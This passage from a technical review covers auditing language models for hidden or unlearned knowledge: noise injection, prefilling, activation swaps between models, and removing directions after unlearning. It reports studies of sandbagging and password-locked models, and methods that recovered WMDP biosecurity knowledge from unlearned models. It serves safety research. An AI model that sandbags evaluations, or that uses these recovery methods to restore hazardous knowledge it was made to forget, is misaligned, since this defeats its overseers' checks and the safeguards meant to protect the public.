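The first and third are versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B, and the second is a version of Llama 3.3 70B. Cywiński and colleagues mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation as secret-related training data, because training on a few narrow examples can leave conspicuous traces in a model's activations. These traces would have made the white-box methods look better than they are.

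The auditor is a smaller model that is told what kind of secret to look for and guesses it from a question and the tested model's reply. Each elicitation method gives the auditor extra information. For fuzzing, this is a reply generated with Gaussian noise added to the hidden states at one layer. The layer and noise strength are the ones that worked best on separate validation questions.

The methods compared with noise included prefilling, which means starting the model's reply with words such as "My secret is:", and sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that breaks an activation into a small number of active features, many of which people can describe in words, such as "references to precious metals".

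The table gives results for direct questions about the secret. The figures are percentages of correct guesses, except for the hidden instruction, where they measure how closely the best of five guesses matched it in meaning. Random guessing would score 50% on gender.

| Extra information for the auditor | Secret word | Hidden instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
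| Reply under noise | 1.4 | 16.8 | 57.1 |
| Reply at high temperature | 1.6 | 23.0 | 59.8 |
| Logit lens | 4.1 | 21.4 | 66.2 |
| Autoencoder features, described in words | 1.4 | 26.3 | 87.0 |
| Autoencoder features, as similar tokens | 2.9 | 42.5 | 60.7 |
| Prefilled answer | 4.3 | 95.9 | 95.5 |
| Prefilled answer under noise | 4.7 | 92.3 | 95.1 |

Noise barely helped. High-temperature sampling did slightly better in all three settings, although the difference was within the margin of error for the word and the gender. Cywiński and colleagues attribute the small gains from noise mainly to less coherent text that sometimes contained a clue, such as an emoji associated with one gender. Sometimes the disturbed model also failed to detect that the question was a demand for the secret and gave an ordinary hint.

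Prefilled answers, which need no access to activations, came close to solving two of the three settings. Only one method did better, a variant in which the model writes the user's next message instead of its own. It scored 7.2, 96.8 and 97.7 on the three settings.

Nearly every method failed to extract the secret word. When the opening of its answer was prefilled, the model rarely refused, but it named the wrong word, often "secret". Cywiński and colleagues found that asking for the word in another language, with the same opening, worked far more often, and they suspect that training had suppressed the English token itself. Noise did not release the word, although such a narrow block seems like the kind of superficial change that noise should disrupt. The paper calls prefilling plus noise "highly effective" in this setting, but its figures don't support this. Noise raised the score from 4.3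 to 4.7 percent, and on the validation questions none of ten openings scored above 2 percent with noise.

The white-box tools did much better on ordinary requests for a hint, where the logit lens doubled the share of correct guesses from 42 to 84 percent. When someone demands the secret, the model can refuse without computing it, so its activations may contain nothing for these tools to detect. This may also make noise less effective, since weakening a refusal helps less if the model has not computed the secret.

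Prompting also worked well on models that were not built for an experiment. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) tested six kinds of elicitation, not including random noise, on two Qwen3 models from the Chinese company Alibaba. These models often give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests but sometimes answer correctly. Across 90 questions, the three most reliable methods were letting the model continue plain text without the usual chat formatting, showing it examples of truthful answers, and fine-tuning it on honest answers about other topics. The examples in the prompt came from the model itself and concerned unrelated questions, so they could not have supplied the missing facts. No method removed all the false answers.

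### Random vectors in Roger's experiments

Roger's results are more encouraging for noise, at least on easy tasks. Most of them come from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers. Roger added a random vector after layer 7 and kept the same vector for a whole batch of sampled replies, so that a helpful vector would show up as a higher rate of disclosure. Roger compared these random vectors with those found by MELBO, a method that searches for vectors with a large effect on later activations without using the model's answers.

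In one test, the prompt contained arithmetic problems in which a black square marked the right option, followed by one in which it marked the wrong option. The model usually chose the marked option in the last problem, but rarely mentioned the square when asked why. It mentioned the square more often when random vectors were added, and more often still with MELBO vectors. Roger counted a reply as faithful if it contained certain keywords, which is a loose test. One reply counted as faithful because it mentioned the mark, even though it went on to defend the option that the model had not chosen.

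In another test, the model was told to answer like a toddler who always gets sums wrong. Noise had a large effect when the model had to answer immediately and a moderate effect when it could reason first.

The hardest test used a password-locked model, which is fine-tuned to do badly unless the prompt contains a password. On 32 competition mathematics problems, noise gave no improvement under greedy decoding. With ordinary sampling, even the best of 100 random vectors gave only a small improvement, which could easily be due to chance. If the model's true accuracy were 10 percent and each vector got one attempt per problem, the best of 100 vectors with no effect would score about 25 percent.

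Roger also tried to build on any rare successes by repeatedly generating 640 solutions under noise and training the model on the best 64. This never clearly beat the same procedure without noise.

In the comments, the developer of MELBO reported that a vector found by a newer version of the method had raised another password-locked model's mathematics score from 3 to 23 percent. So some directions do unlock a model of this kind. But random noise is spread thinly over all directions, so noise strong enough to push the model far along the right one would disturb everything else too. Methods that target particular directions, such as those in the previous section, avoid much of this disruption.

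### Noise in the weights

Tice and colleagues looked for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could, by adding random noise to the model's weights. This disturbs every layer at once. They measured the improvement ratio, which is the model's best score with any noise divided by its score without noise.

In early results, Mistral-7B had a ratio of 2.48 when instructed to fail the WMDP questions, compared with 1.05 when asked to do its best. Two password-locked models had ratios of 3.12 on WMDP and 5.0 on school mathematics problems. When Mistral Large was given a note saying that it would not be deployed if it did too well at mathematics, its accuracy fell to 66.6 percent on 30 problems, but two noisy versions of the model got all 30 right.

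These ratios can exaggerate how much ability the noise restored. A model that follows an instruction to answer four-option questions wrongly might score 8 percent. If noise only made it stop following the instruction and guess at random, it would score 25 percent, for a ratio of about 3. Guessing wouldn't raise scores this way on the mathematics problems, which offer no options. Each ratio also uses the highest of about 500 scores, so some improvement is likely even in a model that isn't withholding anything.

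A year later, the UK AI Security Institute ran a tougher test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained models, some of which sandbagged, and another team tried to identify the ones that did. The sandbagging models had learned to underperform on chosen tasks unless given a password, one of them by imitating the outputs of a weaker model. After the game, the researchers added noise to the two sandbagging models from the final round, both based on Llama 3.3 70B.

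The improvement ratio averaged 1.094 on tasks where these models were sandbagging and 1.038 on other tasks. The difference was statistically significant, but the two ranges overlapped heavily. Models that had only been instructed to fail had ratios of about 2. The trained sandbaggers' ratios were lower partly because they had less performance to recover. Judging by one model's scores with the password, full recovery would have given it ratios between 1.2 and 1.9, depending on the task, which is still well above the average of 1.094.

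Taylor and colleagues also found that the ratio mostly tracked how far a model's score had fallen below that of the original Llama model (a correlation of 0.74). The relationship was much the same when the model was given the password and was no longer sandbagging. Noise therefore showed that a model could do better, but not why it was doing badly. The assumption that noise hardly ever helps an honest model did not hold.

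Training on a single correct example was far more effective than adding noise. It raised the score of one model that was withholding what it knew from 28 to 64 percent on a set of hacking challenges. Giving the model its password raised the score only to 41 percent, so the training must have done more than restore the abilities it was withholding.

### From secrets to unlearned facts

Taylor and colleagues mention shallow unlearning as one way a developer might accidentally produce a sandbagging model. Where unlearning has only taught a model to withhold an answer, these experiments should be a fair guide to the effect of adding noise. Refusal training comes closest to this case, since it does little to the model's knowledge of the fact. DPO with an invented answer is similar, except that noise could make the model give the invented answer as easily as the true one.

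Adding noise is less likely to recover knowledge after other unlearning methods. Cywiński and colleagues' models had to keep their secrets usable, because training rewarded them for using the word, the instruction or the gender in all their other replies. Unlearning doesn't reward a model for keeping a forgotten fact usable. Gradient ascent can weaken the steps that retrieve the fact, and adding noise will not repair them. Noise is even less promising against RMU, which already pushes hidden states towards random ones. More randomness would be more likely to hide any surviving trace of the answer than to reveal it.

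This ranking is a prediction, because no experiment described here included a full sweep of random noise across these unlearning methods. The nearest evidence is the modest recovery in Xiang and colleagues' random-vector control, which used models unlearned with "I don't know" answers, a case that favours recovery.

Noise can improve even models that have no hidden knowledge. If it raises an unlearned model's score, comparing that model with a retain model therefore matters here too, using the same number of noise strengths and random draws for both.

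Failing to recover knowledge by adding noise is much weaker evidence than succeeding. Noise revealed little about the user's gender in models that revealed it about 95 percent of the time with a prefilled answer. Auditors should therefore try prefilled answers first, and should not treat a failed noise test as a sign that the knowledge is gone.

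## Swapping hidden states between models to measure how deep unlearning goes

Random noise gives an auditor little control over what replaces the original activation. With a second version of the same model, the auditor can run both versions on the same text and copy a hidden state from one (the donor) into the other (the recipient). If the recipient then gives the answer, it may have come from the donor's state or from the recipient's own knowledge.

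The swap makes sense only if both models represent text in much the same way. Full, retain and unlearned models usually do, because they start from the same weights and differ only in fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) introduced patching between models to compare an original model with fine-tuned versions that were better at tracking the things a text mentions. The fine-tuned versions used the same internal mechanism as the original, with additions.

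### How the Unlearning Depth Score works

Lee and colleagues use such swaps to compute the Unlearning Depth Score, which runs from 0 to 1. A score of 0 means the unlearned model's hidden states still support the forgotten answers as well as the full model's do. A score of 1 means the unlearned model's states support those answers no better than a retain model's do. They always put the swapped states into the full model, because it can still give the answers.

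The auditor first splits each reference answer into an opening and the part that contains the fact. In "The author's full name is Hsiao Yun-Hwa", only the name counts, because any fluent model could predict the words before it. The auditor then feeds in the question and the whole reference answer, and records the probability that the full model assigns to each token of the name. Because the model does not generate the answer itself, it cannot refuse or choose other words.

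Next, the auditor runs the retain model on the same text and copies its hidden states after layer $\ell$ into the full model, at the positions where the full model predicts the tokens of the fact. The full model's later layers then run as usual. If the fact has tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, $x$ is the text before them and $p$ is the full model's probability, the average loss per token is

$$\Delta^{\text{ret}}_\ell = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Bigl[\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p\bigl(y_t \mid x, y_{<t},\ h_\ell \leftarrow h^{\text{ret}}_\ell\bigr)\Bigr].$$

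A large loss means that the full model's state at that layer contains something useful that the retain model's state lacks. The auditor repeats the swap at every layer and keeps the set $K$ of layers where the loss exceeds 0.05, a fall of about 5 percent in each token's probability. In the 16-layer model that Lee and colleagues used most, an average of about 11 layers per question exceeded this threshold. Six of the 400 questions had no such layer and were excluded.

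The auditor then makes the same swaps with the unlearned model as the donor, which gives a loss $\Delta^{\text{unl}}_\ell$ for each layer. Dividing it by the loss from the retain model's states gives the share of the knowledge that unlearning has removed at that layer:

$$R_\ell = \min\left(1,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{\Delta^{\text{unl}}_\ell}{\Delta^{\text{ret}}_\ell}\right)\right).$$

The score for one question is the average of these ratios, with more weight on layers where the retain model's states cost more:

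$$\text{UDS} = \frac{\sum_{\ell \in K} \Delta^{\text{ret}}_\ell\, R_\ell}{\sum_{\ell \in K} \Delta^{\text{ret}}_\ell}.$$

The weights cancel the denominators of the ratios, so the score for each question is the total loss from the unlearned model's states, after capping, divided by the total loss from the retain model's states. The model's overall score is the mean of these scores. The retain model's losses need computing only once for each full model. After that, scoring an unlearned model took 19 seconds at 1 billion parameters and about three minutes at 8 billion.

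### One answer, layer by layer

Lee and colleagues give an example in which a model has unlearned TOFU authors by DPO, with "I don't know" as the preferred answer. The target fact is the phrase "historical fiction". They compare the swaps with the logit lens, decoding the hidden states of all three models with the full model's unembedding and measuring the losses in the same way. The table shows the layers they report, out of 16 numbered 0 to 15.

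| Layer | Swap: retain loss | Swap: unlearned loss | Ratio | Lens: retain loss | Lens: unlearned loss | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | below 0.05 | – | – | 0.375 | 0.250 | 0.667 |
| 7 | 0.053 | −0.059 | 0.000 | 0.312 | 0.812 | 1.000 |
| 9 | 0.346 | 0.039 | 0.113 | 1.375 | 1.375 | 1.000 |
| 11 | 0.838 | 0.088 | 0.105 | 1.250 | 2.062 | 1.000 |
| 13 | 1.299 | 0.299 | 0.230 | 0.926 | 2.465 | 1.000 |
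| 15 | 1.713 | 0.436 | 0.254 | 1.713 | 0.436 | 0.254 |

For the swaps, the unlearned model's losses at layers 9 to 15 add up to 0.862, with the negative value at layer 7 counted as zero. Dividing this by the retain model's total of 4.249 gives 0.203, close to the 0.209 that Lee and colleagues report over all layers. The same calculation for the logit lens gives 4.549 / 5.951, or 0.764, compared with their reported 0.801. An auditor would therefore conclude that unlearning had removed about a fifth of the knowledge if they used swaps, but about four fifths if they used the logit lens.

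### Why the logit lens disagrees

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that a hidden state can contain an answer that the logit lens cannot decode, because only the last layers have to match the unembedding. Earlier layers can represent a concept along any direction that later layers can use. Consistent with this, *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* found that the statistical pattern of hidden states differed more between layers that were further apart.

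Suppose that a middle layer represents "historical" as $h = 3u$, where $u$ is a unit vector, and that the unembedding scores the word by its dot product with another unit vector, $w$. If $u$ and $w$ are perpendicular, the logit lens gives the word a score of $w \cdot h = 0$. If a later layer adds $w(u \cdot h)$, the state becomes $3u + 3w$, and the score rises to 3. The middle layer already contained the information, but the logit lens skips the later layer that makes it readable. A swap includes that layer, because the full model's later layers process the copied state.

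The figures for layer 13 suggest that something like this happened to "historical fiction". Under the logit lens, the unlearned model's state lost 2.465, while the state of the retain model, which had never seen the author, lost 0.926. A state that merely lacked the fact should be about as readable as the retain model's, so unlearning must have changed something else as well. The full model's last two layers could undo most of that change, since the unlearned model's state lost only 0.299 when swapped into the full model. Those layers couldn't have supplied the answer alone, because the retain model's state lost 1.299 in the same place.

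At layer 15 both methods give the same figures, because only the unembedding remains to be applied. A loss of 0.436 means that each token of "historical fiction" keeps about 65 percent of its original probability, on a geometric average. This should also be roughly right for the unlearned model's own output, because unlearning hardly changes the unembedding. Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024) found a similarity above 0.999 between the unembedding before and after unlearning in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*. An auditor who supplied the opening of the answer and looked at the next-token probabilities would probably have found the answer without any swap, which weakens the example as evidence for internal auditing.

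The last layers also count most in the score. Layer 15 alone has 40 percent of the weight among the printed layers, and layers 13 and 15 together have 71 percent. A retain state usually does more damage the later it enters, because the full model has fewer layers left to correct for it. The score therefore depends heavily on states close to the output, although it is meant to measure depth.

The logit lens works better on models that have not unlearned anything. Kim and colleagues, who developed TULIP, used swaps to find the layer where each answer token formed in a full model. They then compared how well three lenses separated the states before that layer from the states after it. The logit lens did best. The other two lenses use trained corrections, and Kim and colleagues suspect that they predict the answer before it has formed in the model.

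An auditor should be more careful with the logit lens on a model unlearned by TULIP, because the training removes what the lens measures at the chosen layer, the part of the hidden state that points towards the answer token. The training would not remove a trace along another direction, and the lens would not detect it. When Kim and colleagues stored the unlearned model's weights with 4 bits each, its forget quality on ten authors fell from 0.89 to 0.30. They suggest that a change along a single direction is too narrow to survive such coarse rounding.

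### Tests on models with known training

To check that the depth score reflects what a model has learned, Lee and colleagues used 60 models whose training data they knew. Thirty had been trained on the 20 TOFU authors in the forget set and thirty had not. They evaluated each model with the depth score and 19 other measures, then calculated how well each measure separated the two groups.

The depth score had an AUC of 0.971, compared with 0.947 for the truth ratio, the best measure that uses only outputs. Of the 900 possible pairs of one model from each group, the depth score ranks about 22 more correctly than the truth ratio does, so an auditor who can't swap hidden states loses little on this test. A depth score of 0.77 separated the groups best, and Lee and colleagues propose it as a threshold for calling a model's knowledge erased.

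However, none of these 60 models had gone through unlearning. The AUC shows that the score can distinguish models that learned the facts from models that never did. It is harder to test whether the score can distinguish an unlearned model that has lost a fact from one that still stores it but doesn't output it. That test would require unlearned models for which we already know which is the case.

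A further test used 150 unlearned models, made with eight methods and many settings. Lee and colleagues checked whether each measure's verdict held up after two changes: storing the weights with 4 bits each, and fine-tuning for one pass through the forget set, known as relearning. For relearning, they compared the change $c_u$ in the unlearned model's score with the change $c_r$ in the retain model's score after the same training:

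$$\text{stability} = 1 - \frac{|c_u - c_r|}{|c_u| + |c_r|}.$$

For example, if the unlearned model's ROUGE score rose by 0.45 and the retain model's by 0.05, the stability would be 1 − 0.40/0.50, or 0.2. The unlearned model would have learned the answers much faster than a model that had never been trained on them, so its earlier ROUGE score had probably indicated successful unlearning too early.

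| Measure | AUC | Stability after rounding | Stability after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning Depth Score | 0.971 | 0.968 | 0.900 |
| Truth ratio | 0.947 | 0.996 | 0.234 |
| Logit lens | 0.927 | 0.959 | 0.812 |
| ROUGE | 0.722 | 0.934 | 0.203 |
| CKA | 0.648 | 0.997 | 0.013 |

CKA compares the overall geometry of two models' hidden states, which can change a lot without any loss of knowledge. Although CKA needs access to the activations, it separated the two groups less well than ROUGE did, so internal access doesn't by itself make a measure better.

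The depth score has its clearest advantage over the truth ratio in relearning. The comparison is slightly uneven, because Lee and colleagues tested each measure only on models that it had classed as unlearned and that had kept at least 80 percent of their general ability. Even so, a truth ratio that looks right before relearning is evidently a poor predictor of what happens afterwards.

### Scores for eight unlearning methods

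For each method, Lee and colleagues also picked the settings with the best combined rating for forgetting, privacy and general ability, without using the depth score. They measured privacy with membership inference, which uses token probabilities to estimate whether a text was in the training data. In the table, a membership score of 1 means these tests gave the same result as for the retain model.

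| Method | Depth score | Membership score |
|---|---|---|
| UNDIAL | 0.871 | 0.091 |
| AltPO | 0.816 | 0.952 |
| SimNPO | 0.739 | 0.816 |
| DPO with "I don't know" | 0.686 | 0.757 |
| RMU | 0.667 | 0.711 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.875 |
| Gradient difference | 0.515 | 0.789 |
| Refusal training | 0.251 | 0.000 |

Only UNDIAL and AltPO pass the threshold of 0.77. Each figure comes from a single setting, and different settings could change the ranking. When Lee and colleagues also used the depth score to choose settings, they selected a higher learning rate for NPO, which raised its depth score by 0.199 to about 0.82.

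UNDIAL trains a model to imitate its own earlier predictions after lowering the scores of the tokens it should forget. It has the highest depth score in the table, but its membership score is close to zero, so its token probabilities differ greatly from the retain model's. A high depth score therefore doesn't prove that the unlearned model behaves like the retain model.

One reason is that the ratio at each layer can't exceed 1. If a retain state causes a drop of 1.0 and an unlearned state causes a drop of 5.0, the ratio is 1, the same as if both drops were 1.0. A model whose hidden states were random vectors would therefore get close to a perfect score, even though it had lost far more than the forget set. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and advise auditors to measure general ability as well.

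### Differences between types of question

An average can also conceal large differences between questions. Lee and colleagues sorted the questions for one refusal-trained model by the kind of fact they ask for:

| Type of answer | Questions | Mean depth score |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 21 | 0.624 |
| Person's name | 15 | 0.025 |
| Book or other title | 88 | 0.038 |
| Biographical detail | 75 | 0.049 |
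| Description | 162 | 0.042 |

The model's overall score was 0.076, and almost half of that came from the 21 yes/no questions. Lee and colleagues suggest that training on "I don't know" changes deeper layers for these questions because the phrase acts as a negation of "yes", whereas it is unrelated in meaning to a name or a title.

A simpler possible explanation is that the score of 0.624 reflects where the fact appears in the answer more than what kind of fact it is. In the yes/no example, the fact is the first word of the answer, so the test measures the model's prediction exactly where refusal training taught it to begin "I don't know". For a name, the test first feeds in an opening such as "The author's full name is", which takes the model past the point where it was trained to refuse. Adding an opening such as "The correct answer is" to the yes/no answers would show which explanation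 holds.

The test's dependence on such openings also limits it to knowledge that fits in a name, a title or a short phrase that a program can mark in the reference answer. Lee and colleagues leave open how to extend it to long answers or to reasoning in several steps, where no single phrase contains the knowledge. A WMDP score would have this problem if it were meant to measure the ability to plan a dangerous procedure as well as recall of isolated facts.

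### Auditing without a retain model

Only $\Delta^{\text{ret}}_\ell$ requires a retain model. Without one, the auditor can still put the unlearned model's states into the full model and average the losses over all layers and questions. Lee and colleagues ranked their 150 models by this average. The rank correlation with the full score was 0.994, and 96.7 percent of the models were within ten places of their position in the full-score ranking.

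This is not very surprising, because all 150 models came from the same full model and had the same forget set. That made the retain model's losses, which set the scale of the full score, the same for all of them. The two rankings could differ only through the capping, the weights and the choice of layers, so the shorter version seems sound for comparing attempts to unlearn the same data from the same model.

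It is less useful for deciding whether any of those attempts was good enough. The auditor can't tell whether an average loss of 0.8, for example, equals the loss from a retain model's states or is only a quarter of it. An auditor using RWKU would have this problem. Lee and colleagues ran all their tests on TOFU, so we don't know how the score behaves on facts that a model learned from thousands of documents.

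### Inserting the answer into a model that never learned it

Kim and colleagues made the swap in the opposite direction, using the full model as the donor and the retain model as the recipient. They gave the retain model, a version of Llama-3.1-8B, questions and answers about ten TOFU authors it had not been trained on. For each token of an answer, they replaced only the hidden state at the current position after a chosen layer with the full model's state. The retain model then predicted the token.

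The retain model alone predicted 61 percent of the tokens correctly, because many words in an answer follow from grammar or from the words before them. With the full model's states, it predicted all of them. The retain model's weights contain nothing about these authors, so the copied states must have determined the other 39 percent.

A swap after the last layer is bound to reproduce the full model's prediction almost exactly, so the perfect accuracy is expected. It is more interesting to see how many layers earlier the swap already works.

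For each token that the retain model could not predict alone, Kim and colleagues looked for the earliest layer from which the swap succeeded at that layer and at every later one. The requirement about later layers excludes chance successes. With $h_k$ for the full model's state after layer $k$, $L$ for the number of layers and $\tilde M_{k+1:L}$ for the rest of the retain model, the layer they looked for is

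$$\ell^* = \min\bigl\{\ell : \tilde M_{k+1:L}(h_k) \text{ predicts the right token for all } k \ge \ell\bigr\}.$$

This layer was often well before the last, and it varied so widely between tokens that TULIP chooses a separate layer for each one. From that layer onwards, a model that has never encountered the author can turn the state into a word, so this step requires no knowledge of the author. Kim and colleagues conclude that unlearning should change the layers that form the answer and leave the later ones unchanged.

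The finding also affects how to interpret a swap at a single fixed layer. Suppose an auditor copies states after layer 15 and the recipient fails to give the answer. This would suggest that the knowledge is gone if the answer token forms at layer 12, but it would mean little if the token forms at layer 25, because even the full model's state would not yet have contained the finished answer. The depth score partly avoids this problem by testing every layer and choosing the relevant ones separately for each question.

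### Does the recipient fill in the answer?

Kim and colleagues chose a retain model as the recipient because a recipient that already stores a fact might complete it without using the swapped-in states. They raise this objection against earlier experiments such as causal tracing within one model, where the later layers may retrieve the fact once the subject is clear. The objection applies to the depth score too, since its recipient is the full model. The swap also leaves the full model's states for the question in place, so the later layers can still use the author's name and everything the full model has added to it.

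The comparison with the retain model addresses much of this. If the full model could restore the fact at some layer without information from the donor, it would also do so when given the retain model's states. The loss $\Delta^{\text{ret}}_\ell$ would then be close to zero, and the layer would drop out. This is probably why the early layers don't count in the "historical fiction" example. If the full model could restore only part of the fact, both losses would shrink, but the ratio would still compare the unlearned model's states with states that certainly lack the fact.

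Lee and colleagues also tested retain models that had seen some of the 20 forgotten authors. One had seen all but two and scored between 0.101 and 0.153 at three model sizes. Another had seen only ten and scored between 0.455 and 0.496. The scores follow the share of authors that each retain model had not seen, 10 percent for the first and 50 percent for the second. Both scores would have been close to zero if the full model had been filling in the answers itself.

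The same results suggest that the full model can use hidden states from a separately trained model. If separate training had made them unusable, whatever facts they contained, the first model's score would have been far above 0.10. The excess was no more than 0.05, so separate training had at most a small effect of this kind.

The comparison gives weaker evidence about partial traces. An unlearned model's hidden state might no longer contain "historical fiction" but still identify the author as one from the training data. The retain model's state would lack that identification. The full model could use the identification to look up the genre in its own weights, and the depth score would then be low even though the answer was gone from the state. The partly trained retain models don't test this case, because each was trained on either all of an author's data or none of it.

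Making the unlearned model the donor and the retain model the recipient would settle such cases. If the retain model gave the answer, the unlearned model's state must have contained it. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the retain model could not decode a trace that requires some knowledge of the author. The two recipients therefore err in opposite directions, and an auditor who has both models can use both.

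### States that the full model cannot use

Swaps into a full model can also miss knowledge. Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, studied a version of Zephyr-7B that had unlearned WMDP's biosecurity questions by RMU, which changed the weights of only the sixth to eighth layers. When they put those three layers into the original model, its accuracy fell from 65 to 30 percent. The original model's remaining layers evidently couldn't recover the answers from the states they received, so a swap at this depth would suggest that the knowledge was gone.

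The unlearned model still held some of the biosecurity knowledge. Sharma and Trivedi took the model's average activation on biosecurity questions, subtracted its average on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, and removed the resulting direction from its states at the seventh layer. Accuracy on held-out questions rose from 31.0 to 48.9 percent, while adding a random vector of the same length one layer earlier left it at 31.2. The method used nothing from any other model, so the extra knowledge must have been in the unlearned model already. The later layers of a full model can correct the moderate change in the DPO example above, but apparently not the much stronger one that RMU makes.

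### Putting the original model's states into the unlearned one

Sharma and Trivedi also used the original model as the donor and the unlearned model as the recipient, replacing the states at every position after one layer. They did this for three unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B:

| Unlearning method | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the original's states | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 30.6% | 63.2% | 6 |
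| ELM | 24.3% | 62.5% | 7 |
| SimNPO | 46.0% | 65.4% | 14 |

All three versions came close to the original model's 65 percent. The knowledge may have come from the donor rather than from the unlearned versions, because replacing the hidden states after layer 6 at every position amounts to running the original model up to that layer and the unlearned model from there on.

Sharma and Trivedi tested whether the unlearned models worked out the answers themselves or took them from the original model. They gave the original model the same questions with the four options in a different order, then copied its hidden states into the unlearned models. The unlearned models picked the letter that was correct in their own version of the question only 11 to 13 percent of the time. In 61 to 64 percent of cases they picked the letter that was correct in the original model's version, so the original model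 had supplied the answer. The experiment shows that the later layers of an unlearned model can still express forgotten knowledge that reaches them, but it does not show whether the model retains any of that knowledge itself.

This weakens the conclusion of a similar earlier study. Hong and colleagues used DPO and gradient difference to unlearn well-known concepts from Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B, then restored the original models' activations inside the feed-forward parts of the last two or three layers. This reversed at least 80 percent of the change in output, by their measure of the difference in logits. They took this as further evidence that unlearning changes how a model retrieves knowledge but leaves the knowledge in place. But the restored activations came from models that still had the knowledge, and they were inserted just before the output, where a donor model's influence is greatest.

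Hong and colleagues' other result does not have this weakness. They restored the output weights of the feed-forward layers, where many researchers think a model stores facts, and left the activations alone. This recovered less than 0.1 percent, so changes to those weights had not made the answers disappear.

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, ran into a similar difficulty with image-classifying vision transformers. They used 12 methods to unlearn one class, such as birds, and then pushed the features associated with that class in the direction of their values in the original model, by ten times the distance between the unlearned and original values. Most methods failed this test because the model recognised birds again. A model fine-tuned afresh without the bird pictures also failed. Its accuracy on birds rose from zero to between 95.7 and 99.6 percent, depending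 on the layer. Jang, Lee and colleagues attribute this to visual features the model had learned before fine-tuning, in its original training. The strong push could also have produced the bird label by itself. In either case, a model can go from zero to nearly full accuracy in this test without having trained on the data it was supposed to forget.

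## Reversing the internal changes that unlearning made

Copying an original model's hidden states into an unlearned model can also copy the answers, so getting the answers back this way doesn't show that the unlearned model still contained them. An auditor can reduce this problem by finding out what unlearning changed inside the model and undoing only that. If the repair is too small or too general to contain the answers, any answers that return were probably still in the unlearned model.

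### The vector that RMU writes

RMU is a natural place to start, because its training objective specifies what should happen to the hidden states. Let $h$ be the original model's hidden state after a chosen layer and $h'$ the state in the model during unlearning. Training minimises a weighted sum of two terms, one for hazardous text and one for harmless text:

$$\|h' - c\,u\|^2 \quad\text{(forget set)}, \qquad \|h' - h\|^2 \quad\text{(retain set)}.$$

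Here $u$ is a random vector of length 1, which the developer draws once and keeps fixed, and $c$ is a large number. The forget term pulls the states for all hazardous text towards the same distant point. The retain term holds the states for other text where they were.

In 2024, two researchers compared the hidden states of Zephyr-7B before and after RMU. On hazardous prompts, the states began to differ sharply at the end of the eighth layer, which the training had targeted, and the unlearned model's states suddenly became much longer there. The unlearned model answered one such prompt with the word "The" and a run of blank lines. The later layers were evidently receiving a large, meaningless vector along with whatever the earlier layers had computed.

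The researchers estimated the direction $\hat u$ of this vector from the average difference between the two models' states on hazardous prompts. They then removed each state's component along it:

$$\tilde h = h - (\hat u \cdot h)\,\hat u.$$

Unlike a swap, this operation cannot supply the answer to a particular question, which matters for an audit. Although the original model was used to help identify the direction, the operation only removes that direction from the unlearned model's states, and it removes the same direction for every question on a topic.

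After the removal, the model wrote coherent sentences again. It regained about 71 percent of the accuracy it had lost on WMDP's biosecurity questions and about 45 percent of what it had lost on the cybersecurity questions. Sharma and Trivedi's version, which found a direction without using the original model, recovered about half of the lost biosecurity accuracy.

RMU changes the vectors that feed-forward neurons write into the hidden state, which may explain why the rest did not return. The researchers suggested that neurons that respond to hazardous text used to write something useful and now write part of the random vector. Removing that vector would cancel their new output without restoring the old one. If so, RMU hides some knowledge and destroys some. The researchers' preliminary tests of this idea were inconclusive.

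Li and colleagues had mainly considered a different threat, in which customers fine-tune a model through a company's service and the company applies unlearning afterwards. Those customers can't edit hidden states, so the weakness matters most when a developer publishes the weights.

### Testing whether the block is a refusal

Removing a single direction can also stop a chat model from refusing harmful requests. If unlearning works by making the model refuse, removing the refusal direction should bring back the forgotten answers.

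In 2026, a researcher tested this on six versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had unlearned WMDP's biosecurity material. Before measuring knowledge, the researcher used separate harmful requests to test whether each direction controlled refusal. Only one model passed, and it had been trained with RMU and ILU, an addition meant to make unlearning withstand later fine-tuning. Removing its refusal direction cut refusals from 98 percent to zero but didn't improve its biosecurity accuracy. The 95 percent confidence interval excluded any gain above 1.4 percentage points. Random directions and a control direction constructed in the same way had no effect either.

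The check on refusals makes this null result informative, because without it the unchanged accuracy might only have meant that the researcher had removed the wrong direction. In this model, the block on biosecurity answers seems to be separate from refusal.

The test was inconclusive for the other five models. Removing the direction only partly reduced refusals in the plain RMU model, and three models unlearned with NPO or gradient difference were too damaged to interpret. The last had learned to say "I don't know", which made refusal a likely explanation, but it already complied with most harmful requests, so there was little refusal to remove.

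The same researcher then removed a different direction, the average shift that unlearning had caused on forget-set prompts. The 2024 experiment had removed the same kind of direction. Removing it raised accuracy from 28.0 to 53.9 percent in the RMU model, from 34.3 to 57.9 in the RMU model with ILU, from 26.6 to 56.4 in the NPO model, and from 34.9 to 42.1 in the "I don't know" model. The original model's accuracy was 73.2 percent. Control directions produced no significant recovery, and scores on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, stayed flat. The gain for the "I don't know" model is somewhat less certain, because the researcher tried 16 settings for that model and reported the best.

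A correct multiple-choice answer doesn't guarantee that the model can use the knowledge. The researcher read a small sample of written replies to questions whose answers had changed after the removal. The reasoning supported the right answer in 40 percent of cases for RMU and 47 percent for RMU with ILU. On questions that these models had answered correctly all along, the figures were only 63 and 60 percent. Many of the unsupported answers therefore reflect a general weakness of the unlearned models, and discarding them all would understate the recovery. The NPO model failed more clearly, writing incoherent text whatever the question, so its rise to 56.4 percent is poor evidence that it had regained a usable ability.

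### Looking at single neurons

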